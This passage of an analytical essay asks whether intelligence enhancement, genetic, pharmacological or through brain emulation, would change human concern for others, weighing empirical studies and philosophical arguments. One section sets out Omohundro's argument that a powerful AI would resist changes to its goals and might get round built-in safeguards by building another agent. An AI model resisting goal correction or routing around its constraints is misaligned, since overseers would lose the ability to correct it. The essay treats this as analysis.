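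Those comparisons have a weakness, because people who choose to join Mensa may differ from equally intelligent people who don't. Schools also choose which children to label as gifted, and a teacher may be less likely to recommend a clever child who bullies others.

Studies that identify children by a test and follow them for decades avoid some of this. When its participants were around fifty, the long-running American study of mathematically gifted children asked them about their lives. Both men and women considered family very important to a meaningful life. On average, men put more weight than women on career success and income, and less on time with family and friends.

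These ordinary priorities are somewhat reassuring, but someone can love their family and not care about anyone else. The study also relied on self-reports and did not test how much participants would sacrifice for a stranger. Most people in the top 1 per cent are between 2.3 and 3 SD above average, so the results apply to modest enhancement but hardly at all to an IQ of 205.

Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with bombs, reportedly scored 167 on an IQ test as a child. His case is evidence that very high intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for others, but individual cases can't show whether it makes such concern more or less common.

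### Why the line cannot simply continue to 7 SD

With a correlation of 0.1, the formula predicts that people 7 SD above average in intelligence would be 0.7 SD above average in concern, but nobody has tested it anywhere near that level. If the 109,984 people in the agreeableness studies had been a representative sample, about 150 of them would have been more than 3 SD above average in intelligence, three or four more than 4 SD, and probably nobody more than 5 SD. Many intelligence tests also stop distinguishing between people well below 7 SD, because everyone at the top gets nearly every question right.

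A straight line can fit the available data very well and still be badly wrong further out. Let *x* be intelligence in SDs above average, and suppose the true relationship bends slightly:

expected concern = 0.1*x* − 0.02(*x*² − 1)

In the general population, the correlation between intelligence and concern would still be 0.1, and the bend would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in concern. At 3 SD above average intelligence, expected concern would still be 0.14 SD above average. At 7 SD, it would be 0.26 SD below average, where the straight line predicts 0.7 SD above.

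Anglim and colleagues looked for curved relationships between intelligence and personality and found little sign of them. The analysis of 966 people's psychopathy scores found no meaningful curve either, but their average IQ was 93, so the group probably did not include anyone with an IQ of 145. These results make a sharp bend within the ordinary range unlikely, but they don't rule out a slight one or a change that begins beyond the range of the data. Such a change could occur, for example, because the first person at 7 SD would have no friends, colleagues or rivals of similar ability, whereas someone at 3 SD can still find some.

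### Why raising intelligence might have a different effect

Even a perfectly measured correlation between intelligence and concern for others may not predict how enhancement would change a person, because it describes differences between people. Suppose that a secure childhood correlates 0.4 with intelligence and 0.25 with concern for others. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.1 between intelligence and concern (0.4 × 0.25), even if neither affected the other. In that case, parents who chose a more intelligent embryo would not make their child more caring, because their choice would not change the childhood they provide.

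Language skill is another possible cause of misleading correlations. *How Cognitive Ability Shapes Personality Differentiation in Real Job Candidates* compares candidates of higher and lower cognitive ability. Ability no longer had a significant effect on agreeableness once the researchers controlled for how well the candidates knew the language. People who struggle with a questionnaire's wording may seem to have a different personality only because they understood the questions differently.

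A correlation of zero can also be misleading. If intelligence made people a little kinder, but clever people tended to grow up in more competitive surroundings that made them a little less kind, the two effects could cancel. Enhanced children raised in an ordinary family would then turn out kinder than the correlation suggests, though those at a highly competitive school might not.

Some benefits of intelligence also depend on having more of it than other people. Clever people often get better jobs and live in safer places, which may be why they are somewhat more trusting. One enhanced person might gain those advantages and become more trusting, but if everyone were enhanced, they could not all get the best jobs, so this source of trust would not grow.

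The direct way to test whether intelligence affects concern for others would be to raise some people's intelligence and compare their behaviour with that of a similar group. No method can yet do this on a useful scale. Anglim and colleagues point out that brain training rarely has lasting benefits beyond the skills people practise, and that raising intelligence seems to require large changes in how people live, especially in childhood. Extra years of school raise IQ by a few points, but they also give children more time with teachers and classmates, which could itself affect how much they care about others.

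## How enhancement itself could change what people care about

Becoming enhanced might affect kindness even if intelligence itself does not. Selecting embryos for intelligence could accidentally change a child's temperament, and parents who choose it may be unusual. The child may grow up lonely and later become powerful. Today's elites often have ambitious parents, odd childhoods and power, so there is some evidence about those influences. But genetic side effects and direct changes to the brain are largely specific to enhancement.

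### Genetic side effects

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so selecting for intelligence also changes other traits. Geneticists measure the overlap between two traits with a genetic correlation, *r*. If *r* is positive, variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and if *r* is negative, they tend to lower it. Because *r* covers only the genetic part of each trait, it can differ from the correlation observed between the traits.

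Breeders of plants and animals use a simple rule to predict side effects:

shift in the second trait = *r* × *S*

*S* is how far selection moves the first trait. Both shifts are measured in genetic SDs, where one genetic SD is the standard deviation that the variants alone would produce. For example, if *S* is 3 and *r* is 0.2, the second trait rises by 0.6 genetic SD.

A shift of 0.6 genetic SD in the second trait is smaller than it sounds. If common variants explain 10 per cent of the variance in that trait, the shift is 0.19 ordinary SD, and someone who would have been exactly average would score higher than about 58 per cent of people. By comparison, if common variants explain 33 per cent of the variance in IQ, one genetic SD is 8.6 points, so an *S* of 3 is a gain of about 26 points.

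*Investigating the Genetic Architecture of Non-Cognitive Skills Using GWAS-By-Subtraction* (Demange, Malanchini and colleagues, 2020) used cognitive test results from 257,841 people to estimate genetic correlations between cognitive ability and many other traits. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the breeders' rule to these estimates.

| Trait | Genetic correlation with cognitive ability | Expected shift if *S* = 3 (genetic SD) |
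|---|---|---|
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.37 | −1.11 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Anorexia | 0.08 | +0.24 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion | −0.12 to −0.25 | −0.36 to −0.75 |

Most of the genetic correlations with intelligence are encouraging. Selecting for intelligence should slightly lower the risk of several serious illnesses. It should also make people a little more cautious, since *Genome-wide analysis of self-reported risk-taking behaviour and cross-disorder genetic correlations* found a genetic correlation of −0.15 between risk-taking and reasoning ability. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* links higher cognitive ability to more willingness to wait for a larger reward.

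Agreeableness has an ordinary correlation with intelligence of about zero, but its genetic correlation is negative. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, estimate that common variants would explain 10.5 per cent of the variance in agreeableness if questionnaires measured it perfectly. An *S* of 3 would then lower agreeableness by 0.12 to 0.24 ordinary SD. If concern for others fell by the same amount, the share of people who care as little about others as today's least caring 1 per cent would rise to between 1.4 and 1.9 per cent.

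The estimate is open to doubt because Demange and colleagues had to rely on early genetic studies of personality. Four years later, *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) reported the first variants reliably linked to agreeableness. It also found essentially no genetic overlap between agreeableness and years of education. The two results are compatible, because the part of education that does not depend on cognitive ability has a genetic correlation of +0.14 with agreeableness, which roughly cancels the negative correlation.

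The genetics of agreeableness also differ more from place to place than those of other personality traits. People with variants for agreeableness are more likely to fill in optional questionnaires, so disagreeable people may be missing from the data. But Schwaba and colleagues found almost the same genetic influences on agreeableness when friends and relatives rated Estonian volunteers, so the results don't just reflect how people like to describe themselves.

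Evidence on empathy is thinner. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) studied the genetics of scores on a questionnaire called the Empathy Quotient. *Autism and psychosis as diametrical disorders of embodiment* reports that high scores go with variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia and anorexia, and low scores with variants that raise the chance of autism. Selecting for intelligence would tend to select against schizophrenia and, going by a genetic correlation of 0.19 in *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health*, slightly in favour of autism. These links are too weak to show that empathy would fall, because two traits that are each weakly correlated with a third can still have almost any correlation with each other. The questionnaire also partly measures how easily people read others' feelings,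 and many autistic people who find that hard care a great deal about others.

### Choosing what to select for

The side effects depend on which abilities the score predicts. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders*, separated reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary. Variants for better reasoning are associated with a lower risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but variants that raise knowledge without improving reasoning are associated with a slightly higher risk of both. The knowledge variants also have a genetic correlation of 0.47 with openness to new ideas and experiences, so an *S* of 3 on knowledge alone would raise openness by 1.4 genetic SDs. People with that score might be more willing to question the values they grew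 up with.

Selecting for years of education would be riskier than selecting for test performance, because the non-cognitive part of education has a genetic correlation of about +0.27 with both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cautions that this part still includes some intelligence that a short test failed to capture.

Raising IQ can also have side effects on traits whose genetic correlation with IQ is near zero. *Transdiagnostic Neurocognitive Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia, Bipolar I Disorder* cites a finding that, of the bipolar risk variants that also affect intelligence, 75 per cent raise IQ. A laboratory that edited only the variants with the largest effects on IQ might therefore raise the risk of bipolar disorder, even though selection across the whole genome would not.

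Some of these correlations, like the scores for IQ, may be weaker when parents choose among their own embryos. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found that the links between psychiatric risk and cognition come only partly from the child's own genes. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), the final version of Schwaba's study, found that family environment seems to distort the results for personality very little.

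Hens show how much selective breeding can change social behaviour by accident. Poultry breeders had long chosen the hens that laid the most eggs, which may have favoured birds that did well at their cage mates' expense. In an experiment published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir instead chose whole cages by their combined performance. Within about three generations, the share of hens dying each year fell from 68 to 9 per cent. Children can't raise their IQ scores by hurting other children, so selecting on a score built on test results is unlikely to favour people who do well at others' expense, but selecting on one built on income or career success could.

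A clinic could offset a known side effect by selecting on both traits at once. With perfect scores, keeping the second trait constant would reduce the gain in the first by a fraction 1 − √(1 − *r*²), which is only 3 per cent if the correlation between the traits, *r*, is −0.25. But Schwaba's score for agreeableness explains only about 1 per cent of the variance, so choosing an embryo that scores one SD higher would make the child only about 0.1 SD more agreeable, and a couple with ten embryos could do little to offset the side effect.

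Using 10 SD of raw selection, the amount in Benson-Tilsen's example, entirely on intelligence would add 50 IQ points and, if Demange's figures are right, lower agreeableness by 0.2 to 0.5 SD. Undoing the fall would take 2.3 to 4.7 SD of selection on the agreeableness score. If the scores for intelligence and agreeableness are uncorrelated, the squares of the two amounts of selection add up to the square of the total, which leaves 8.8 to 9.7 SD for intelligence and a gain of 44 to 49 IQ points. The correction could be no better than the questionnaire used to measure agreeableness, though, and agreeableness includes politeness and trust as well as compassion.

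### Who chooses enhancement

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen points out that people who choose enhancement despite several good reasons to be wary of it may be unusually inclined to ignore such reasons. Adults who enhance themselves might be reckless, selfish or overconfident, and parents who enhance their children might distrust rules and experts. A country that allowed enhancement against international pressure might also ignore agreements on AI.

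Nobody has measured this effect, but we can estimate how large it could be. Suppose the tendency to break norms correlates 0.3 with willingness to use enhancement. If only the most willing person in a thousand used it, the average user would be about 1 SD above the general average in norm-breaking. Adults who enhanced themselves would keep that whole difference, but their children would inherit only part of it, because genes explain only about 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in personality (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025, *Personality Genomics*). If the figure is 40 per cent and both parents are 1 SD above average, their children will be about 0.4 SD above average. If only one parent is above average, the figure for the children falls to about 0.2 SD. This may be the more common case, because couples are hardly more alike in the genetics of personality than strangers are.

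The effect would shrink as enhancement spread. In an American survey published in 2023, about 38 per cent of people said that if they were already having IVF, they would probably use free embryo screening to improve a child's chance of getting into a leading university. If that many people used screening, the same correlation would put the average parent who used it only 0.3 SD above the general average in norm-breaking, and the average child of those parents about 0.1 SD above it.

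Self-selection like this already affects every elite that people have to strive to join. Company founders and politicians are probably more overconfident than most people, because overconfidence makes people more likely to try. With enhancement, however, parents make the choice, so bold parents could give their children both enhanced abilities and some of their own boldness.

### Growing up enhanced

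The first enhanced children might be smarter than every adult they knew. Benson-Tilsen suggests they could become too impressed by their own abilities and stop listening to advice, including about when it is acceptable to break a rule. Adults might also be worse at passing on their values to such children, and at noticing when the children were mistaken or lying.

The closest evidence comes from exceptionally gifted children. In Australia, the educational researcher Miraca Gross followed 60 young people with IQs of 160 or more. Those whose schools let them skip several years mostly made good friends, while many of those who stayed with their age group were lonely, and some still found friendship difficult as adults. The schools did not choose at random which children skipped years, so other differences between the children may explain part of this result. The study also did not show that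 the lonely children cared less about other people.

Persecution might be worse than loneliness. Benson-Tilsen thinks that if enhancement became controversial, people might turn on those who had it, and that enhanced people could become selfish, nihilistic or reckless in response. But research on war finds that people who have lived through wartime violence often become more cooperative and join more local groups, though their generosity goes mainly to their own side. Persecuted enhanced people might therefore become devoted to each other and indifferent to everyone else instead. That would be more dangerous to others than selfishness because they would act together.

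Some parents may also want an enhanced child to serve a cause. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill, for example, was raised by his father to carry on the work of the reformer Jeremy Bentham. His father taught him Greek from the age of three and kept him away from other boys. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he wanted came about, and he fell into a long depression. He remained a reformer but rejected much of Bentham's view of human nature. One case proves little, but it suggests that a brilliant child can absorb a parent's cause completely and still revise it later.

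Studies of twins and adopted children find that growing up in the same home does not usually make people more alike in personality, as Schwaba and colleagues explain. Parents have more influence over beliefs and loyalties. They strongly affect which religion their children belong to, and they affect their children's politics at least until the children leave home. So a parent with a cause is more likely to change what a child believes is worth doing than how kind the child is. But these studies cover ordinary families, so they can't show what happens to a child whom strangers recognise as enhanced.

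Prodigies, royal children and the heirs of the very rich already grow up under similar pressures. Enhanced children would differ in two ways. Their parents would have chosen their abilities, perhaps for a purpose, and thousands of enhanced children could be about the same age. They would make good friends for one another, which would help with loneliness, but they might then come to want mainly each other's approval.

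### Wealth and power

Many people believe that power corrupts, and some well-known experiments seemed to confirm it. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to cut in front of other drivers and pedestrians. In the laboratory, volunteers who had thought about people poorer than themselves took more sweets from a jar meant for children. Other psychologists found that people who wrote about a time when they had power became worse at seeing another person's point of view.

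Several of these results have failed to replicate. Researchers who repeated the road studies did not find that drivers of expensive cars behaved worse. About twenty laboratories repeated one of the experiments in which people recalled having power and found no effect on perspective-taking.

Field experiments also give little support to the idea that wealth makes people selfish. In a Dutch city, economists pretended to misdeliver letters to rich and poor homes, some with visible cash inside. The rich households returned more of them. After allowing for how much more the poor needed the money, the economists found no difference in generosity. Sweden's lotteries are a better test, because chance decides who becomes rich. Winning has no clear effect on how often the winners or their children commit crimes.

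The evidence on power is stronger when people have real control over others' money. In a Swiss experiment, each leader could take a larger payment at the expense of a group. Leaders with more followers and more options took more, and leaders who had scored well on honesty beforehand were also affected. In Brazil, the government audited the spending of towns chosen by lottery. Mayors who still had to answer to voters because they could stand for re-election stole about 27 per cent less than mayors in their final term.

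So wealth alone probably has little effect on people's motives, while power that nobody can check makes them behave worse. It is harder to say whether such power changes what people care about or only lets them act on what they already wanted, though the result for everyone else might be much the same either way.

Power would affect enhanced people as it affects any elite, except that they couldn't lose their intelligence the way a mayor can lose office or a rich person can lose a fortune. Benson-Tilsen also worries that a large early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members rarely criticised each other, and that the public might trust them too much. Both would weaken the checks that seem to keep powerful people honest.

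### Changing the brain directly

Drugs can change how people treat others. In a British experiment published in 2015, volunteers could give up money to spare a stranger electric shocks. Those who had taken a placebo gave up about 44p per shock, and those who had taken one dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant, gave up about 73p. Volunteers usually minded hurting the stranger more than hurting themselves, but levodopa, which raises dopamine levels in the brain, removed that difference.

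Longer treatment can have much larger effects. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that imitate dopamine, and some patients begin to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively. A study of about 3,000 patients found such problems in 17 per cent of those taking these drugs and 7 per cent of the others. Many had never behaved this way before, and some lost their savings before anyone connected the behaviour with the drug. The behaviour often stops when the doctor lowers the dose.

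Dopamine also helps the brain learn, so a drug that made adults learn faster might well act on it and change what they wanted. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes the more ambitious idea of finding the molecules that control stages of brain development and using them to give adults a child's ability to learn. These adults might also become as easy to influence as children, in which case their values would depend heavily on who they spent time with during treatment.

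Electrical and magnetic stimulation can also affect moral judgement. In a 2010 experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain area above the right ear that helps people work out what others intend. The volunteers then temporarily judged failed attempts to harm someone a little less harshly.

Implants deep in the brain can do more. In one Dutch case, an implant let a man with severe Parkinson's disease move again but made him manic, and his doctors could not find a setting that avoided this. They turned it off so that he could decide with a clear mind, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Cases like this are rare, and critics point out that the literature on personality change keeps citing the same few patients. Implants in the parts of the cortex that control movement or speech, such as Neuralink's, are probably less likely to affect motives. Adding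 connections to the areas people use for planning and judgement would be riskier.

These effects all come from treatments that doctors designed for something else. Most are reversible, but the effects of a genetic edit or a neuron transplant would not be. Ordinary people already take drugs that alter their motives, but rarely to gain abilities that nobody else has.

### Motives in an emulated brain

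Benson-Tilsen considers the risk of distorted values much higher for brain emulation than for other methods. Selection, editing and implants all start from a working human brain, but engineers would have to rebuild an emulated brain from a scan and make every part work.

The parts of the brain most closely tied to motivation may be the hardest to rebuild. Structures beneath the cortex have more varied cells than the cortex does, so scientists would have to study many more types of neuron to model them accurately. Some of these neurons also release hormones and other chemicals that spread well beyond their synapses, and a wiring diagram does not show where those chemicals act. If Byrnes is right that compassion and the wish for approval begin in the hypothalamus and brainstem, engineers would be most likely to make mistakes in the regions where concern for others originates.

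Engineers would also be less likely to notice those mistakes. Benson-Tilsen expects them to copy what they can and work out the rest by trial and error. If an error in the cortex stopped an emulation from speaking or doing arithmetic, they would find it within minutes. But an emulation that no longer felt guilt could still do excellent mathematics, and it would remember how it used to talk about right and wrong.

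Brain injuries can impair concern for others while leaving intelligence intact. In 1999 neurologists described two adults who had damage to the front of the brain from before they were sixteen months old. Both scored normally on intelligence tests, but they lied, stole and showed little guilt. There were only two patients, and their damage was in the cortex, so these cases do not show how often a faulty emulation would turn out the same way.

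No one can estimate the size of the risk until somebody has emulated at least a mammal well enough to compare its behaviour with the original's. But if one emulation were faulty, a thousand copies of it would all start with the same fault. A genetic side effect could not spread this way, because a thousand children selected with the same flawed score would still differ from one another, and most would probably be kind.

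## Human values under extreme intelligence and self-modification

The changes in motive described so far would mostly happen by accident. A person who became vastly more intelligent and could rewrite their own mind might change their motives on purpose. Probably only an emulation could reach that point quickly. The reasons for trusting modestly enhanced people, who would still have ordinary human brains, get weaker as someone rewrites more of their brain. Since nobody has observed a mind like this, the debate about what it would want relies mostly on philosophical argument.

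### Why a mind might protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would try to keep its goals. Such a machine chooses the actions it expects to best achieve its goals, and it would judge changes to its own software the same way, including their effects on everything it does afterwards. Learning faster would serve its goals from then on, but changing the goals themselves would make its future self work towards something else, which is a loss by its present standards. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist tries to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent should resist, because the change would lead it to destroy the books it now wants to protect.

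The same reasoning seems to apply to people. In the essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die and knows they would if he took it.

If this is right, a kind person who gained the power to rewrite their mind would stay kind, but a cruel person would refuse to become kind for the same reason. It would therefore matter more who gets this power first.

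Omohundro mentions a few exceptions and credits one of them to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by making itself want revenge, even if taking it would leave the agent much worse off, and then showing its enemy the change. This gives the enemy a strong reason not to attack. People already try to look vengeful to deter attacks, but they can't prove they mean it. An emulation could perhaps prove it by letting a rival inspect its software, so a mind that began without malice might add some for protection.

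### Why the argument fits people badly

Unlike Omohundro's machine, which has a goal and can find out what it is, people have many motives that often conflict, and they know less about them than they think. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and chose the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked why he had chosen it. Very few men noticed. Some cited the smile of the woman in the new photograph, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

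The brain also seems to have more than one way of deciding what is worth doing. Habit leads people to repeat whatever worked before, while deliberation lets them compare the likely results of different actions. The two can conflict, as when someone keeps eating cake they have decided not to eat. A person who wanted to protect their values would first have to decide which of these motives counted as their values.

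Omohundro expects a self-improving agent to remove conflicts between its preferences because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off. But an agent can often resolve a conflict in more than one way. A woman who loves her own children most and also believes that every child matters equally could give up the belief or stop favouring her children. Logic does not determine which, and her choice might depend on her mood or on who last spoke to her.

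Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the deliberate part of the brain may already contain a fairly consistent set of values, which habit and impulse hide. This would make it easier to work out what someone wants, but it still wouldn't be safe to discard their habits and impulses, because a lot of everyday kindness is a quick response to another person's face or voice. Someone who kept only their deliberate goals might want very little for strangers.

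People also change their values willingly. They have children, join religions and move abroad knowing that they will probably care about different things afterwards. Some wish they had better motives. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others as most people do. Self-modification would let him acquire that desire. The argument about goal preservation implies that he would refuse, but only if he most fundamentally wants to keep his lack of concern.

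### Many small changes

Gandhi refuses the pill that would turn him into a murderer. Alexander then offers him another million dollars to take a weaker pill, which would reduce his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. Gandhi accepts, because with 99 per cent of his reluctance left he will almost certainly never kill anyone, and the money could save many lives.

Suppose Gandhi is willing to let his reluctance to kill fall to 95 per cent but no further. After five pills he has reached that limit, but he now minds killing a little less and would be comfortable with 90 per cent. If every version of Gandhi accepts a further fall of five points, then after a hundred pills he has a hundred million dollars and no objection to murder, though no single change seemed large to him.

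Gandhi could avoid this by looking ahead. If he expects the first pill to lead to the hundredth, he should treat it as the murder pill and refuse. Or he could take five and make sure he takes no more. Alexander suggests that he give his most valued possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar precaution in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age,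 he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that this man cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to someone else.

The nobleman's plan depends on a second person whose mind has not changed in the same way. An enhanced person could also appoint someone, but the appointee would have to hold out against a far cleverer mind. Rules built into the mind may not work any better. Omohundro considers a machine designed with a revulsion against altering its own code, and expects it to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to do the work. A person who had sworn never to edit their conscience might likewise make an edited copy of themselves and put it in charge.

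It is also unclear whether the young man's values should prevail. His older self may just be greedy, or he may have learned that the scheme would ruin the peasants. Someone who could permanently lock in their values at twenty-five would also lock in their mistakes. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about who should shape the world after advanced AI, argues against locking in the moral opinions of any group alive today, including humanity as a whole.

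### Competition between altered minds

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, gives a more everyday version of the Gandhi problem in *Technology will destroy human nature*. Someone who can edit their own feelings has a bad day and makes themselves permanently slightly happier. Permanent bliss, which used to seem unappealing, now seems a little less so. They make another small adjustment, and can always make more.

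Sotala also worries about what competition would do to people who could alter themselves. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then moved some of the copies to a new dish, over and over. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell or build a protein coat, so the shortest strands copied fastest and took over. After 74 generations the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to about 220.

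Sotala fears that human minds could shrink in the same way. Friendship, play and love helped our ancestors survive, and until now nobody has been able to remove them. If people could, those who removed whatever did not help them compete might end up running the world. Emulations would make this much faster, because their owners could copy the most productive ones and leave the rest unused.

A ruthless minority could take over even if everyone else protected their own values perfectly, and its speed would depend on its growth advantage. Suppose one person in a thousand removes their concern for others, and this lets the group's numbers, including copies, grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. The group would make up half the population after about 700 years. With a 10 per cent advantage it would take 72 years, and if its numbers doubled each year relative to everyone else's, it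 would take ten.

The calculation assumes that concern for others is a handicap, but it may not be, since people who can trust one another spend less on guards and lawyers. Spiegelman's RNA also lived in a dish where it only had to copy itself, whereas people can anticipate competitors and pass laws in response. Sotala discusses Bostrom's proposal for a single worldwide authority strong enough to control this kind of evolution, but expects all such efforts to fail. That seems too pessimistic if change takes centuries, but reasonable if it takes a decade.

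### Carlsmith's argument

Supporters of human enhancement often say that AI is dangerous because its values would be slightly wrong, and that people are safer because they already have human values. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether the argument against AI also condemns people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a powerful mind pushes the world as far as it can towards values that are slightly wrong, the result will be almost worthless.
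2. Some mind will eventually have that much power and use it.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, and would still differ after they had thought about them for a long time.
4. Therefore a future directed by almost anyone else's values would be almost worthless to you.

The first step is Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that human values have many parts and losing even one could ruin everything. A mind that valued everything we do except variety might find the best experience and replay it forever. A mind that did not care about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that gave them pleasant illusions.

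For the third step, Carlsmith borrows the usual account of why AI goes wrong. Soares expects the first machine minds to have conflicting parts, as human minds do, and their final goals to depend on how those conflicts happen to work out. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct false beliefs but not goals. If so, two people who started with nearly the same values and reflected carefully could end up with very different ones. Carlsmith imagines people who all want to fill the universe with pleasure but settle on slightly different definitions of it, so that each might regard the others' universe as wasted.

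Writers on AI use "paperclipper" for an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. By this argument, most people are paperclippers from one another's point of view. Your own values may also change when you read a book or fall in love, so someone who fully accepted the argument would trust only their present self with the future.

### Two measures that part at the extremes

The first step relies on an idea called extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Two measures may give the same results in every familiar case but completely different results in the most extreme ones. A very powerful mind would look for extreme cases because its measure is highest there.

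Suppose Ben cares only about pleasure. Ann cares about pleasure and friendship and thinks neither is worth anything without the other, so she scores a life like this:

Ann's score = √(pleasure × friendship)

The first three rows of the table describe ordinary lives. The last two describe Ben and Ann, in that order, each with 1,000 units of resources to divide between pleasure and friendship.

| Life | Pleasure | Friendship | Ben's score | Ann's score |
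|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Good | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Ben's ideal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ann's ideal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Ann and Ben rank the ordinary lives in the same order, so they might go through life thinking they share the same values, even though Ben's ideal is worthless to Ann.

The result depends on Ben caring nothing for friendship. If he gave it a tenth of the weight in a formula like Ann's, he would spend 900 units on pleasure and 100 on friendship, and Ann would score his ideal at 300, which is 60 per cent of her maximum. The result also depends on how Ann combines pleasure and friendship. If she averaged them, her scores for the ordinary lives would be the same to one decimal place, but she would give Ben's ideal 500, the same score as her own ideal. So the choices people make in ordinary life may reveal very little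 about how fragile their values are.

Carlsmith cites a related objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples each remove an entire value, which is an unusual kind of small difference. A drawing of a face looks wrong without a nose, but computer programs that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave the nose out. Most people give at least some weight to pleasure, friendship, variety and truth, so the gap between two people may usually be more like the 60 per cent case. Some gaps are wider, though, as several of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of people enjoying perfect illusions.

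### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith does not accept the conclusion that everyone else is a paperclipper. The essay calls the assumptions behind it questionable and says that supporters of value fragility still have to explain when and why two similar measures diverge. Carlsmith also expects a great many people to use even total power far better than a paperclipper would.

A commenter on the essay objects that ordinary population growth adds billions of people who do not share our exact values, yet few of us would be better off in a world with a tenth as many people. This is a good reply to the view that different values are dangerous in themselves, but it does not answer Carlsmith's argument, which is about what someone would do if nobody could stop them.

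The value fragility argument also uses a much higher standard than ordinary concern for others. Someone could fill distant galaxies with things you consider pointless and still keep everyone on Earth safe and free. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so someone who ruled it could leave the solar system to its inhabitants and give up at most a hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars. Even very weak concern for people could be enough to motivate that. Value fragility is therefore a strong reason to doubt that another person would create your ideal universe, but a much weaker reason to expect them to harm you.

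### Whether reasoning widens concern

Some philosophers hope that greater intelligence would make people morally better. This depends partly on whether moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, is correct. If such truths exist, a vastly intelligent person should be good at finding them. But that person would also have to care about them, and the truths would have to be acceptable to the rest of us.

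The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning tends to widen moral concern. People who have to justify themselves to a group cannot simply say that something is good for them, because everyone else could say the same. They have to give reasons others could accept, which means giving weight to other people's interests. Outsiders have interests too, so it is then hard to justify limiting concern to the group. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they intended.

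In that book Singer argued mainly from consistency, which does not require moral truths. But a person who never tries to justify their actions to others is not inconsistent, and someone who needed nobody would have little reason to justify them. Singer later defended objective moral truths that reason can discover. On that view a selfish superintelligence would be making a mistake, but it might not care about correcting it.

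Singer has also argued that evolution explains why we favour our relatives and our own group, and that this is a reason to trust those feelings less. Dale and Saad (2024) consider such arguments among the best reasons science gives for changing our values (*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*). However, evolution presumably explains sympathy too. A very intelligent person who accepted this reasoning might give up favouritism and become impartial, or might stop feeling bound by sympathy.

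*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a man who wants to be more altruistic and improves himself in steps, each approved by the previous version of him, until he reaches the absurd point of caring even about things like rocks. In the discussion that followed, some readers thought the first step was already a mistake because "more altruistic" was too vague to be a safe instruction. Another replied that the original man should have no veto over conclusions whose reasons he has not yet heard; an eighteenth-century man, for example, might have opposed rights for black people on the grounds that women would want rights next.

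Both replies have some force, but neither gives the man a way to tell moral progress from a series of errors while it is happening. One reader imagined him asking an AI to make him clever enough to judge which steps were safe, but the AI would first need to know which ways of making him cleverer were safe.

Concern for more beings might not protect us either. A mind that cared equally about every possible being might decide that our land and energy would do more good if happier creatures had them.

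### Whether people would converge on reflection

People might also come to agree because they are alike, even if there are no moral truths to find. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, but their wishes might move closer together if both learned that neither exists. This works only for disagreements about facts, and they leave open how much people's values would converge.

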